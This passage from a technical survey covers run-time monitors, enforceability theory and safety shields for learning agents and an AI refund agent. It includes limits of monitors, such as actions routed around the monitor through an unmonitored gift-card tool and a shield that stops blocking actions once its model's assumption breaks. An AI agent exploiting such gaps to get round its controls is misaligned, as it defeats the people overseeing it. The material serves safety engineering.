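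Both methods deal with violations of safety assumptions, which can be detected at a definite step. If the assumption is only that a manager will eventually answer, no single step shows that it has been violated. Bloem and colleagues also describe a proposal in which the controller compares the environment's behaviour with a counterstrategy and calls a human operator some steps before a possible failure. Under the two-step deadline, the refund agent could alert a second manager after one step without an answer. Without a deadline, someone at the shop has to decide how long the agent should wait before alerting anyone.

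A controller can also do its best when it cannot guarantee success. In *Best-Effort Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin say that one strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal against every permitted environment strategy that the other does, and against at least one more. A *best-effort* strategy is one that no other strategy dominates. Such a strategy always exists, and if some strategy achieves the goal in every permitted environment, every best-effort strategy does too. Finding one is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis. Their algorithm builds a controller that follows a winning strategy wherever there is one, and elsewhere follows a strategy that would succeed if the environment cooperated.

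The shop's two rules are unrealizable without an assumption, but they have a best-effort strategy, in which the agent makes no payment until the first approval, then pays what it owes and answers every later request immediately. An agent that never pays is not making its best effort, but one that never sends a summary can be, because the permitted environments include a manager who approves only cases without a summary. To exclude that manager, the engineer has to add an assumption about how managers treat summaries.

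A best-effort strategy gives no protection once an assumption has failed. In an example from Aminof and colleagues, the environment is assumed to continue a particular pattern of requests. After it breaks the pattern, a best-effort agent has no further obligations. A best-effort strategy helps when the assumptions are true but too weak to guarantee success.

### Repairing the specification or the controller

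If an assumption turns out to be wrong, a program can try to replace it while the system is running. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) does this for a learning agent whose actions pass through a shield. One of its test cases is a mine pump with two rules. The pump must run one step after the water is high, and must be off one step after methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both rules.

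When a monitor detects a violation, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what has happened. If the new specification is realizable, the system builds a new shield from it. If not, the program uses a counterstrategy to weaken the guarantees as well. In the mine, it changed the first rule so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired specification is realizable and that the new assumptions and guarantees still permit every trace the old ones did.

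They trained agents while the original assumption held, then tested them in a mine where that assumption could fail. Rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
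| learning agent with a fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
| learning agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |

The adaptive shield restored compliance with little loss of reward compared with the fixed shield. In a second test, with the Atari game *Seaquest*, once a submarine's oxygen fell to a certain level, it ran out twice as fast as the specification assumed. A shield built on the original assumption failed in every test run. The adaptive shield always kept the submarine from running out of oxygen and earned an average reward of 58.8. A shield built in advance from the correct model scored 75.6, but this difference may be due to chance, since there were only five training runs of each and results varied widely between runs. Two methods that learn to respect constraints without a shield also kept the submarine safe, but scored only 20.0 and 22.5.

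"Success" here means satisfying the repaired guarantees, which can be weaker than the original ones. In the mine this made sense, because running the pump when methane is present is worse than letting the water rise. In *Seaquest*, the repair kept the oxygen rule but no longer required the submarine to reach some of its assigned places. For the shop, weakening either the payment rule or the approval rule could make the rules realizable, and realizability alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The shop would have to specify which rules the program must never change.

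Meng and colleagues leave the task unchanged and give the robot new skills. Their system, INPROVF, first uses a language model to describe the robot's surroundings and current controller in English. From these descriptions, the task and the violated assumption, the model then proposes new skills. A conventional program checks whether the specification is realizable with them. If it is not, the system turns the counterstrategy into feedback in English and the model tries again. For the robot whose cup becomes empty on the way, one new skill is turning back before the forbidden region, which lets it return the cup to its table, wait for someone to fill it and resume the task.

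An earlier repair method by the same group relied on formal search alone and was too slow for large state spaces. In the new system, the language model replaces that search, and the check still rejects any proposal that would not work in the formal model. Meng and colleagues demonstrated the system on 12 violations across different tasks, workspaces and numbers of states. For the refund agent, a new skill might be calling a second manager when the first is away. The check would confirm that this call makes the rules realizable only under the assumption that the second manager answers.

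## What a run-time monitor can enforce

A shop can place a *monitor*, a program that reads the trace one step at a time, between its AI agent and its other systems. This is useful if the shop doesn't want to replace the agent with a synthesized controller, or has no reliable model of how its customers and managers behave. Some monitors only report violations, while others can halt the agent, block its actions or change them. The rules a monitor can enforce depend on which of these it can do.

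### Four verdicts on an unfinished trace

A monitor has to judge a case while it is still open, when whether a rule holds may yet change in either direction. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) therefore defines four verdicts for LTLf rules.

| Verdict | Trace so far | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|
| currently satisfied | satisfies the rule | at least one violates it |
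| currently violated | violates the rule | at least one satisfies it |
| permanently satisfied | satisfies the rule | all satisfy it |
| permanently violated | violates the rule | all violate it |

Exactly one verdict applies to any trace. The two current verdicts, which the paper calls temporary, can change at any step. Once the verdict on a rule is permanent, the monitor can stop checking that rule.

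The next table shows one case under two rules. The response rule G(q → F m) requires a summary for the manager after every request, and the approval rule ¬p W a forbids a refund call before an approval.

| Event | G(q → F m) | ¬p W a |
|---|---|---|
| step 0: request (q) | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| step 1: summary (m) | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| step 2: approval (a) | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied |
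| step 3: refund call (p) | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied |
| step 4: second request (q) | currently violated | permanently satisfied |
| the case closes | permanently violated | permanently satisfied |

Because no unfinished trace can confirm or refute the response rule, it gets a permanent verdict only when the case closes.

If the agent had paid at step 1, it would have permanently violated the approval rule, and reporting the violation afterwards would not have recovered the money. To prevent a violation, the monitor has to compute the verdict an action would lead to before allowing it. This is easy for the approval rule. Under the response rule, no action in an open case makes a violation permanent, so the monitor has nothing to block until the case is about to close. If the agent closes its own cases, the monitor can stop it from closing one while a summary is outstanding,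 but the agent may then leave the case open forever.

### Monitors that can only halt the agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system's steps and terminate the system before a violation. Firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems work this way.

1. The monitor observes a single run, so it must be possible to judge each trace on its own. This excludes hyperproperties such as the rule that the agent's outputs reveal nothing about a medical note.
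2. The monitor does not know what will happen next. Suppose the trace so far violates the rule, although some continuation would satisfy it. The system might stop at this point, so the monitor has to prevent the trace from getting this far, and in doing so it also prevents the good continuation. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule exactly only if a violation, once it has occurred, is beyond repair.
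3. The monitor has to intervene after finitely many steps, so every violating trace must have a finite prefix that already violates the rule.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The response rule fails the second condition. While a request has no summary, the trace violates the rule, but a later summary would repair it. Halting the agent at that point would prevent the summary. In an example from Schneider, once a seller has taken a payment, a monitor allows only delivery of the service. The seller can still stop without delivering, and no halting monitor can prevent that.

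Schneider implements such a monitor as a *security automaton*, which reads each step before the system takes it. If the automaton has a transition for the step, the system may proceed. Otherwise the monitor terminates the system. The approval rule needs two states, "not yet approved" and "approved", and the first has no transition for a refund call without an approval. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules, so the shop can write and test one monitor for each rule.

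A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than the one the shop cares about. For example, Schneider describes a rule that limits information leaks by forbidding a program to send anything after it reads a file. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

All this assumes that the agent cannot alter the monitor's state and that every relevant action passes through the monitor. If the agent can also pay customers through a gift-card tool that the definition of p leaves out, the automaton will never register those payments.

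### Actions that a monitor can only observe

Schneider also pointed out that not every safety property is enforceable. "No user waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource" is a safety property, as is any rule with a fixed deadline, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the system, because time keeps passing after the halt. Halting does work if the limit is a number of execution steps, because no further steps are counted.

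*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into an exact condition. It divides actions into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the system, and *only observable* ones, such as clock ticks, which the monitor can record but not prevent. A monitor on the refund agent's tool calls can control refund calls and summaries, but can only observe requests, approvals and the bank's reports.

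Let U be the set of traces that can occur, such as those in which time never stops, and let O be the set of only observable actions. A rule P is *enforceable* if some algorithm can accept or reject each next action, given the trace so far, in such a way that

- it always reaches a decision;
- it accepts every action in O that can follow an accepted trace;
- the traces in U that it accepts at every step are exactly the traces in U that satisfy P;
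- it accepts the empty trace.

The third condition requires both *soundness*, meaning that no violation gets past the monitor, and *transparency*, meaning that the monitor never stops a run that complies with the rule.

Basin and colleagues prove that, provided an algorithm can recognise the finite traces in U, P is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions. First, the empty trace must satisfy P. Second, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the start of some permitted trace. Third, every violating trace in U must have a finite prefix that ends in a controllable action and cannot be extended to a trace that satisfies P. An action that the monitor can observe but not control can therefore never complete a violation.

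The approval rule passes this test because a violation always happens at a refund call, which the monitor can block. The rule "pay within three days of the request" fails the test. Suppose the clock ticks once a day and three ticks have followed a request without a payment. The agent can still pay before the next tick, so the trace complies and the monitor has to accept it. If the agent doesn't pay, the fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor must accept that tick too because it cannot stop the clock.

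An agent can satisfy the same rule by paying on the first day, so the rule is realizable even though a halting monitor cannot enforce it. The agent can choose whether to issue a refund call, but the monitor can only prevent one.

A monitor can enforce rules about time if they impose a waiting period rather than a deadline. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a system must refuse logins for three time units after a failed attempt. The monitor cannot prevent the failed attempt or the passage of time, but only a login can break the rule, and the monitor can block logins. By the same reasoning, a monitor could enforce "no refund within a day of a change to the customer's bank details".

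Whether a rule passes the test also depends on which proposition the engineer puts in it. The rule ¬s W a forbids a success report from the bank before an approval. It fails the test even if the bank never reports success without a refund call. If a call comes before an approval, the approval might still arrive before the bank's report, so the monitor has to let the call through, and then it can't stop the report. The shop has to enforce the stricter rule ¬p W a instead, which forbids the call itself before an approval.

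An algorithm can check whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is given as a finite automaton or an LTL formula, and U as a finite automaton. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the rule. In the worst case this takes far less computation than checking realizability. If the formula also contains time limits such as "within 3 days", the problem becomes EXPSPACE-complete. The problem is undecidable for pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack and can express rules such as "after a failure, undo every earlier action in reverse order". When a finite automaton or formula is enforceable, the algorithm's construction also yields a monitor.

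Even when a rule is enforceable, the monitor may let the agent reach a state where the monitor can no longer prevent a violation. In the earlier example of the car heading for a cliff, the car breaks the rule only when it falls, and a monitor that waits until the last moment cannot stop the fall by blocking an action. Braking in time requires a model of how the car moves, which a shield adds.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

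Terminating the agent is a drastic response to one bad call. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can halt it or drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can halt it or insert actions, and an *edit automaton* can do all three.

The rules that a monitor can enforce with these powers depend on how strictly we interpret transparency. Under *precise* enforcement, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it processes the next. If the program can produce any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties. The monitor must already have changed something by the time a prefix violates the rule, so if that prefix had a compliant continuation, the monitor would have interfered with a compliant run. Suppression is still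 useful in practice, because the agent can continue after the monitor blocks a call.

Under *effective* enforcement, the monitor's output only has to be equivalent to the original run, so the monitor can delay actions. An edit automaton can then enforce any property of finite traces. It withholds every action until the whole sequence satisfies the rule, then releases them. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with a market where customers must pay for the apples they take. If a customer takes apples first, the monitor withholds that action until the customer pays, then outputs both actions together.

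The shop could use the same method for the rule that a summary must follow every refund call, G(p → F m). The monitor would withhold the call until the agent had written the summary. But this can block an agent that would have complied without the monitor. Suppose the agent waits for the bank's report so that it can include the result in the summary. The bank never receives the withheld call, so it sends no report and the agent never writes the summary.

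Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement for programs that need an action's result before they can continue, which is how most tool calls work. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), say it is unrealistic to assume that a monitor can buffer actions. For agents whose tool calls are irreversible, Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate which decides on each call before it runs can enforce only safety properties. An edit automaton can enforce more, which Ray proves using the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come. Letting the gate substitute a different call does not let it enforce any more rules.

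A monitor can delay less by holding only the call that would break the rule. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* studies monitors that may delay controllable events but must pass on uncontrollable ones immediately. If the agent issues a refund call before it is approved, such a monitor can hold the call until the approval arrives. Holding the call changes the order of events, which transparency does not allow, so the paper replaces transparency with a weaker requirement called *compliance*, under which only the controllable events must keep their order. A call can also become outdated while it is held, for example if the customer withdraws the request.

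A monitor that can insert actions can enforce some deadlines. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that can act even if the system does nothing. It divides events into those the monitor can suppress, those it can cause and those it can only observe. One example is a data-protection rule that requires a company to delete a user's data within 30 days of a request. The monitor cannot prevent the request or stop the clock, but it can trigger the deletion just before time runs out. For this to work, the time between two clock ticks must exceed the sum of the system's processing time, the monitor's processing time and two message delays.

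These rules refer to particular users and records, and no algorithm can decide for every such rule whether it is enforceable. The researchers therefore define a subset of formulas that are all enforceable, and a program checks whether a formula belongs to it. Their later tool, EnfGuard, enforced realistic rules at up to 1,000–10,000 events per second.

If the refund monitor may issue refund calls itself, it can enforce "pay within three days". It cannot enforce both that rule and the approval rule, because the manager may not answer in time. A monitor that can cause actions as well as prevent them has the powers of a controller, and its rules must be realizable. It still cannot insert every action that would help. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor may lack the passwords or keys that an action requires, and the refund monitor should not be able to produce a manager's approval.

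### Editing inputs as well as outputs

A pacemaker cannot halt or wait for a monitor to finish checking. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, designed monitors, called enforcers, for systems that must respond at every step. An enforcer first reads the inputs and changes them only if they would leave no output that satisfies the rule. It passes the resulting inputs to the program, reads the program's outputs, and changes those only if they would break the rule. It may not delay, add or drop a step.

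In one test, the rule for a pacemaker was that signals from the heart's upper and lower chambers must never arrive together, and that the device must never stimulate both chambers at once. A deliberately faulty heart model supplied the signals. The enforcer corrected both the heart's signals and the pacemaker's outputs, and increased the average running time by 12%.

Pinisetty and colleagues state without proof that two separate one-way enforcers cannot enforce a rule that links inputs and outputs. Under the approval rule, for example, an enforcer that handles only the agent's outputs cannot detect whether an approval has arrived, so it risks either letting through an early refund call or blocking a legitimate one. An enforcer that handles only the inputs must pass them on before the agent decides whether to pay. It could satisfy the rule by inserting an approval at the start of every case,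 but this would alter runs that already complied. A single enforcer with access to both inputs and outputs records whether an approval has arrived and blocks only the early calls.

The power to edit inputs also makes more rules enforceable, but sometimes only because the enforcer can falsify an input. A synthesized controller needs a suitable output for every input, whereas a synchronous enforcer can choose both, so it needs only one suitable pair of input and output in each state. For example, the rule from the safety game, "pay within two steps of the request, never before approval", is unrealizable. If two steps pass without an answer from the manager, every input without an approval leads to a violation. The algorithm of Pinisetty and colleagues would therefore change the input to one that contains an approval and, if the agent still did not pay, add the refund call to the output. The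 edited trace would satisfy the rule even though the manager had not approved the refund.

Editing an input changes what the agent reads but not what happened. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this by treating inputs and outputs differently. Its monitor disables an output by dropping it. It disables an input by closing the channel the input would arrive on, and may have to supply a default value so that the system does not wait forever. If the system is not ready for an input, the monitor can accept and discard it, but for the environment the input has still occurred. For example, if a monitor discards a customer's second message, the agent's record stays in order, but the customer believes the shop has received the message.

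Changing an input makes sense when the original is likely to be wrong, as with a faulty sensor. Even then, the rule may allow more than one correction. Suppose the rule forbids an approval and a rejection of the same refund in one step, but both arrive. Dropping either message satisfies the rule, and the basic algorithm of Pinisetty and colleagues chooses at random among the permitted inputs. If it drops the rejection, the agent may pay a refund that a manager has refused. The shop can prevent this by specifying that the monitor always keeps the rejection. For inputs that record someone's decision, such as a, it is safer still to let the monitor observe them but not change them.

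## Building a shield around a learning agent

A monitor that blocks only the action that would break a rule can act too late. Suppose a car heading for a cliff moves 3 metres per step, and braking can cut this by 1 metre per step. Once it starts braking, it still covers 2 + 1 = 3 metres. If the edge is 2 metres away, the car has broken no rule yet, but every remaining action leads to a fall. A *shield* blocks the earlier action that would bring the car so close at that speed. A program finds that action in advance by solving a safety game on a model of the car.

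The refund agent's approval rule needs no such foresight, because the agent can always comply by waiting, but a rule that the shop's refund account must never be overdrawn would. If the account holds £500 and the agent has issued £400 in refunds that have not yet left the account, another refund of £200 looks affordable but will overdraw the account later. A shield for this rule would have to track payments in transit.

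Agents that learn by trial and error need protection from the start, because an untrained agent cannot know which actions cause damage. It still has to explore, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes as trying new actions to gather information.

### The water tank's rules and its model

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with the 100-litre water tank from earlier, where 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open and 0 to 1 litre flows out whatever its setting. The tank also has a heater, and the agent has to learn how to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, the rules are:

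G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (X X close ∧ X X X close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (X X open ∧ X X X open))

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and the third requires a valve that has just opened to stay open for two more steps.

The shield combines two automata. The *specification automaton* reads the valve setting and the level at each step, and enters an error state when a rule is broken. Its state records whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The *abstraction automaton* describes what the tank can do. It enters its own error state if the level changes in a way the flow limits rule out, such as rising while the valve is closed. Three labels for the level are enough to state the rules, but the abstraction must divide the level more finely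 because the shield has to distinguish 93 litres from 94.

Neither automaton includes the heater, and the abstraction gives only the range of each flow, not how likely each value is. The computation needed to build a shield therefore depends on the rules and the abstraction, regardless of how complicated the rest of the system is.

### From the game to the thresholds

Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction automaton. At every step the environment chooses the next observation, and then the agent chooses a valve setting. The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches its error state while the tank is behaving as the abstraction allows. It wins if the tank behaves in a way the abstraction rules out before that happens. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the losing states into one error state and all the states where the abstraction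 has been violated first into one "paradise" state, which leaves a game with 602 states.

The fixed-point computation described earlier then gives the winning region W. When the game is in state g and the environment presents observation l, the shield allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state. For the tank, the worst possible flows determine the limits. The table assumes that the valve has held its previous setting for at least three seconds.

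| Proposed action | Worst case | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open at 93 litres | 2 in, 0 out | 95 | 97 | 99 | allows |
| open at 94 litres | 2 in, 0 out | 96 | 98 | 100 | blocks |
| close at 4 litres | 0 in, 1 out | 3 | 2 | 1 | allows |
| close at 3 litres | 0 in, 1 out | 2 | 1 | 0 | blocks |

The shield therefore never lets the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 but 94 + 3 × 2 = 100. When low water forces the valve open, the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

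The algorithm finds the upper limit by working backwards. It first removes the state "98 litres, open for two seconds", where closing the valve breaks the three-second rule and leaving it open may raise the level to 100 litres. Then it removes "96 litres, open for one second", because the valve has to stay open and the tank may reach the state just removed. The state "94 litres, closed for three seconds" remains because the agent can leave the valve closed, but opening it there is no longer safe.

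Some blocked actions would have been harmless. If the agent closed the valve at 3 litres and nobody drew any water for three seconds, the level would stay at 3. The shield still blocks the action because, in the abstraction, water could flow out during that time.

### Acting before or after the agent's choice

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose any action, then leaves a safe choice unchanged and replaces an unsafe one. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the preemptive shield offers only "close", while the post-posed shield changes "open" to "close" if the agent chooses it.

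Preemptive shields require a learning algorithm that accepts a different list of actions at each step. Post-posed shields work with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished learning. They also need to find only one safe action, which is often faster than finding all of them (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*).

When a post-posed shield replaces an agent's action during training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from the action it chose but didn't take. If the agent chose "open" and the shield closed the valve, the training program can assign "open" either a penalty or the reward received for closing. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions after a single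 step.

"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" argues that a shield does not prevent learning algorithms from converging. The environment and the shield together form a larger decision problem of the same kind, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems converges on this one. The argument generally requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. At 50 litres, for example, "close" takes effect if the valve opened ten seconds ago, but the shield overrides it if the valve opened one second ago. An agent that observes only the water level would see the same action produce different results at the same level. A post-posed shield still keeps such an agent safe, but the convergence argument no longer applies to that agent.

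### Correctness and minimal interference

The proof of correctness has two parts. First, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, because every state in W has, for each possible observation, an action that leads back into W. Second, the shield's state includes the state of the specification automaton, so it records any violation. While the game stays in W, the automaton cannot reach its error state unless the tank has already behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow.

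*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if the action could endanger safety. If the shield blocks an action, the environment must have a way to force a violation after that action while behaving as the abstraction allows. Because the rule is a safety property, the violation comes after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second environment that agrees with everything observed so far and gives every behaviour allowed by the abstraction some chance of occurring. In this environment, the blocked action would carry a non-zero probability of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield cannot distinguish the two environments, so it has to block the action.

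Interference is therefore minimal only for a given abstraction. If the engineer knew only that the inflow was at most 3 litres per second, the upper threshold would fall to 90 litres, because 90 + 3 × 3 = 99. A shield built on that model would block actions between 90 and 93 litres that a shield built on a more precise model allows.

An abstraction that permits too few environment behaviours is more dangerous. Suppose the model limits inflow to 2 litres per second, but the real inflow can reach 3. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 96 after one second, although the model allows at most 95. The game is now in the paradise state, where every action counts as safe, so the shield stops blocking actions and the tank may overflow. The abstraction is the assumption A in the implication A → G, so a run that violates it counts as won. This is reasonable when computing the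 shield, which can't be expected to work in every environment, but an engineer should at least set an alarm to go off when the game enters the paradise state.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four kinds of problem, using an ordinary desktop computer.

| Task | Safety rules | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|
| robot on a 9 × 9 grid | no crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s |
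| robot on a 15 × 9 grid | no crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s |
| submarine in the game *Seaquest* | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers | not stated |
| water tank | the formula above | under 1 s |

On the grids, only the unshielded robots accumulated negative rewards. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The car's shield had only one input, which sides of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's score. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, so a real submarine would need sensors to measure them.

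How the shield was connected to the learning algorithm also mattered. On the larger grid, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe choices found the best path. On the smaller grid, a robot trained with large penalties and no shield did not reach the maximum reward. The paper plots rewards but does not count violations, so it does not show how many accidents the shields prevented.

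### Rules about numbers

A shield that works only with true-or-false propositions can require an impossible value when those propositions describe numbers. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a car engine, where μ is the relative error in the air-fuel mixture. The first proposition is |μ| < 0.2 and the second is |μ| < 0.02. Suppose the engine has just left its high-power mode, so the rule now requires |μ| < 0.02, but the actual value is 0.3 and both propositions are false. A shield that changes as little as possible makes the second proposition true and leaves the first false, which would require |μ| to be both below 0.02 and at least 0.2.

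Wu and colleagues find such combinations in advance and prevent the shield from using them. At run time, the shield converts its true-or-false output into a number, favouring one close to recent values to keep the signal smooth. For 13 specifications, including ones for cars, drones and blood-sugar control, computing the shield took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds, and each correction took less than half a millisecond. Unlike the original water tank, theirs has the thresholds 4 and 93 written into the rules, so the engineer has to look ahead by hand instead of letting the game do it.

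Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, generalise the approach to a logic in which comparisons between numbers replace propositions. In their example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the agent answers with an integer y, under two rules:

- If x < 10, then y must be greater than 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y must be at most x at the same step.

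An agent can satisfy both rules by always outputting 10. Suppose instead that the environment's inputs x are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and a learned agent's outputs y are 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs satisfy both rules. At the fifth step, y must be greater than 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because the current x is 10. The shield therefore replaces 11 with 10, the only value that satisfies both rules.

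The method sorts the infinitely many values of x into a few classes by the responses they allow. An ordinary solver can then handle the resulting true-or-false problem, and a second solver converts its answers back into numbers. The engineer can build the shield from the whole winning region or from a single winning controller. A single controller is quicker to compute, but a shield built from it also corrects safe answers that differ from the controller's. If several corrections are possible, the shield can choose the one closest to the agent's original answer. On the 13 specifications from Wu and colleagues, finding a numerical correction took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method.

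### Continuous movement

Robots choose speeds and angles from a continuous range. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) build shields for this case. They focus on a weakness of many earlier shields, which can reach states where no action satisfies all the rules. They call a shield *proper* if it has a safe action in every state. To check this before deployment, they test whether the specification is realizable, treating the robot's observations and the shield's memory as inputs and the robot's action as the output.

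The check does not show whether the rule is the right one. In the paper's introductory example, an agent on a line moves from x to x + a and must never go below 0. The paper's rule is that if x < 1, then a must be at least −1. But from x = 0.5 this rule permits a = −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. The correct condition is x + a ≥ 0. Kim and colleagues call their rule highly simplified. Both versions are realizable, so a shield could enforce the faulty one without any violation while the agent repeatedly went below 0.

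Some of Kim and colleagues' rules depend on the past, such as one that stops the robot going round in circles by forbidding it to return to a region within a fixed number of steps. In general, no algorithm can decide whether rules that refer to earlier numerical values are realizable. They show that the problem becomes decidable if the current state and action fully determine the next values that the rule mentions, because the engineer can then rewrite the rule without referring to earlier values. This requires a reliable model of the robot's movement.

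In the paper's main test, a robot knew its own position and its target's position, but could detect the obstacles between them only by measuring distances in a fixed set of directions. Without a shield, it succeeded in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. More training did not bring the collision rate to zero. The paper reports that the shield made the robot safe without reducing its success rate.

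### Rules that change during operation

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a safety rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) divides the area the robot can see into grid cells and computes one small shield for each cell in advance, assuming that the cell contains an obstacle. With 400 cells, preparing a separate shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles would require solving 2^400 games.

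When the robot sees several obstacles, the program combines their shields by keeping only the actions that every shield allows. This may leave no action, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another allows only a right turn. The program removes such states with the same fixed-point computation as before.

Combining shields works because a safety rule has a single most permissive controller, which allows every action that any safe controller could take. Liveness rules have no such controller. Under F p, the refund agent may wait at any particular step, but a controller that always allows it to wait also allows it never to pay. This is one reason shields usually enforce only safety rules.

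Obstacles may lie just beyond the robot's view, so each shield treats everything outside the visible area as forbidden. After every move, the program tries to switch to a new shield for the new view. If the robot's position is not safe under the new shield, the program keeps the old one, which still guarantees safety as long as the obstacles do not move.

Preparation took about 3 minutes with the coarsest grid and 19 with the finest. In 70 randomly generated tasks, updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new one. But the model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so updates that take seconds are too slow for a robot moving in real time. The shields were safe in every run, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

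### A toolkit for training with shields

Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has seen little practical use in reinforcement learning, partly because researchers had to connect the synthesis tools to their training programs by hand. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield and attaches it to any environment that uses the standard Gymnasium interface. The user supplies a model of the environment, a safety property and the level of risk to tolerate. Writing the model is still the hard part, but the software generates it automatically for a collection of small grid worlds.

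In one of these worlds, an agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. Pranger and Könighofer set the tolerated risk to zero and assumed worst-case behaviour from the opponent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent was caught more and more often and still got little reward. In another world, slippery tiles can push the agent into lava. Shields that tolerated a small risk allowed a few violations early in training. The unshielded agent learned to get a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. Each result is an average over five runs. The library examines every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments.

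### The cost in reward and the need to keep the shield

In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. However, a shield that replaces unsafe actions may choose replacements that don't help with the task. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction lets the shield substitute any safe action, and a poor choice can stop the agent from achieving anything.

Jin and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that learned a route across a small grid without a shield. They then blocked the route and added a shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop". The agent stayed safe, but it walked up to the new obstacle and never moved again. In a second grid, a gate on the route was closed until the third time step. The same shield made the agent wait and then take the shortest route, but only because the gate opened soon.

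Their alternative looks further ahead. If the agent's plan would become unsafe within the next N steps, it simulates how the agent and the shield would interact nearby, then picks the action with the best expected result. With N = 0, the agent went in a loop in the first grid. With N = 1, it reached the goal in 6% more steps than the shortest route, and with N = 2, in 5% more. The longer horizon raised the computing time from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds per step. The method does not guarantee good routes when obstacles move.

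Removing a shield after training is riskier than adding one. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a post-posed shield, which replaces the agent's unsafe choices, must stay on whether those choices earn the reward of their replacements or are punished. If they earn the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to avoid them, and its final policy will probably contain some. Punishment makes them less attractive but does not guarantee that the agent has stopped making them. An agent trained with a preemptive shield has never been able to try an unsafe action, so it has not learned what such actions do. Safe reinforcement learning also gets harder when the agent sees only part of the environment's state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* covers this case, and in its experiments exploration was safe only with a shield.

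## When the guarantee is a margin or a probability

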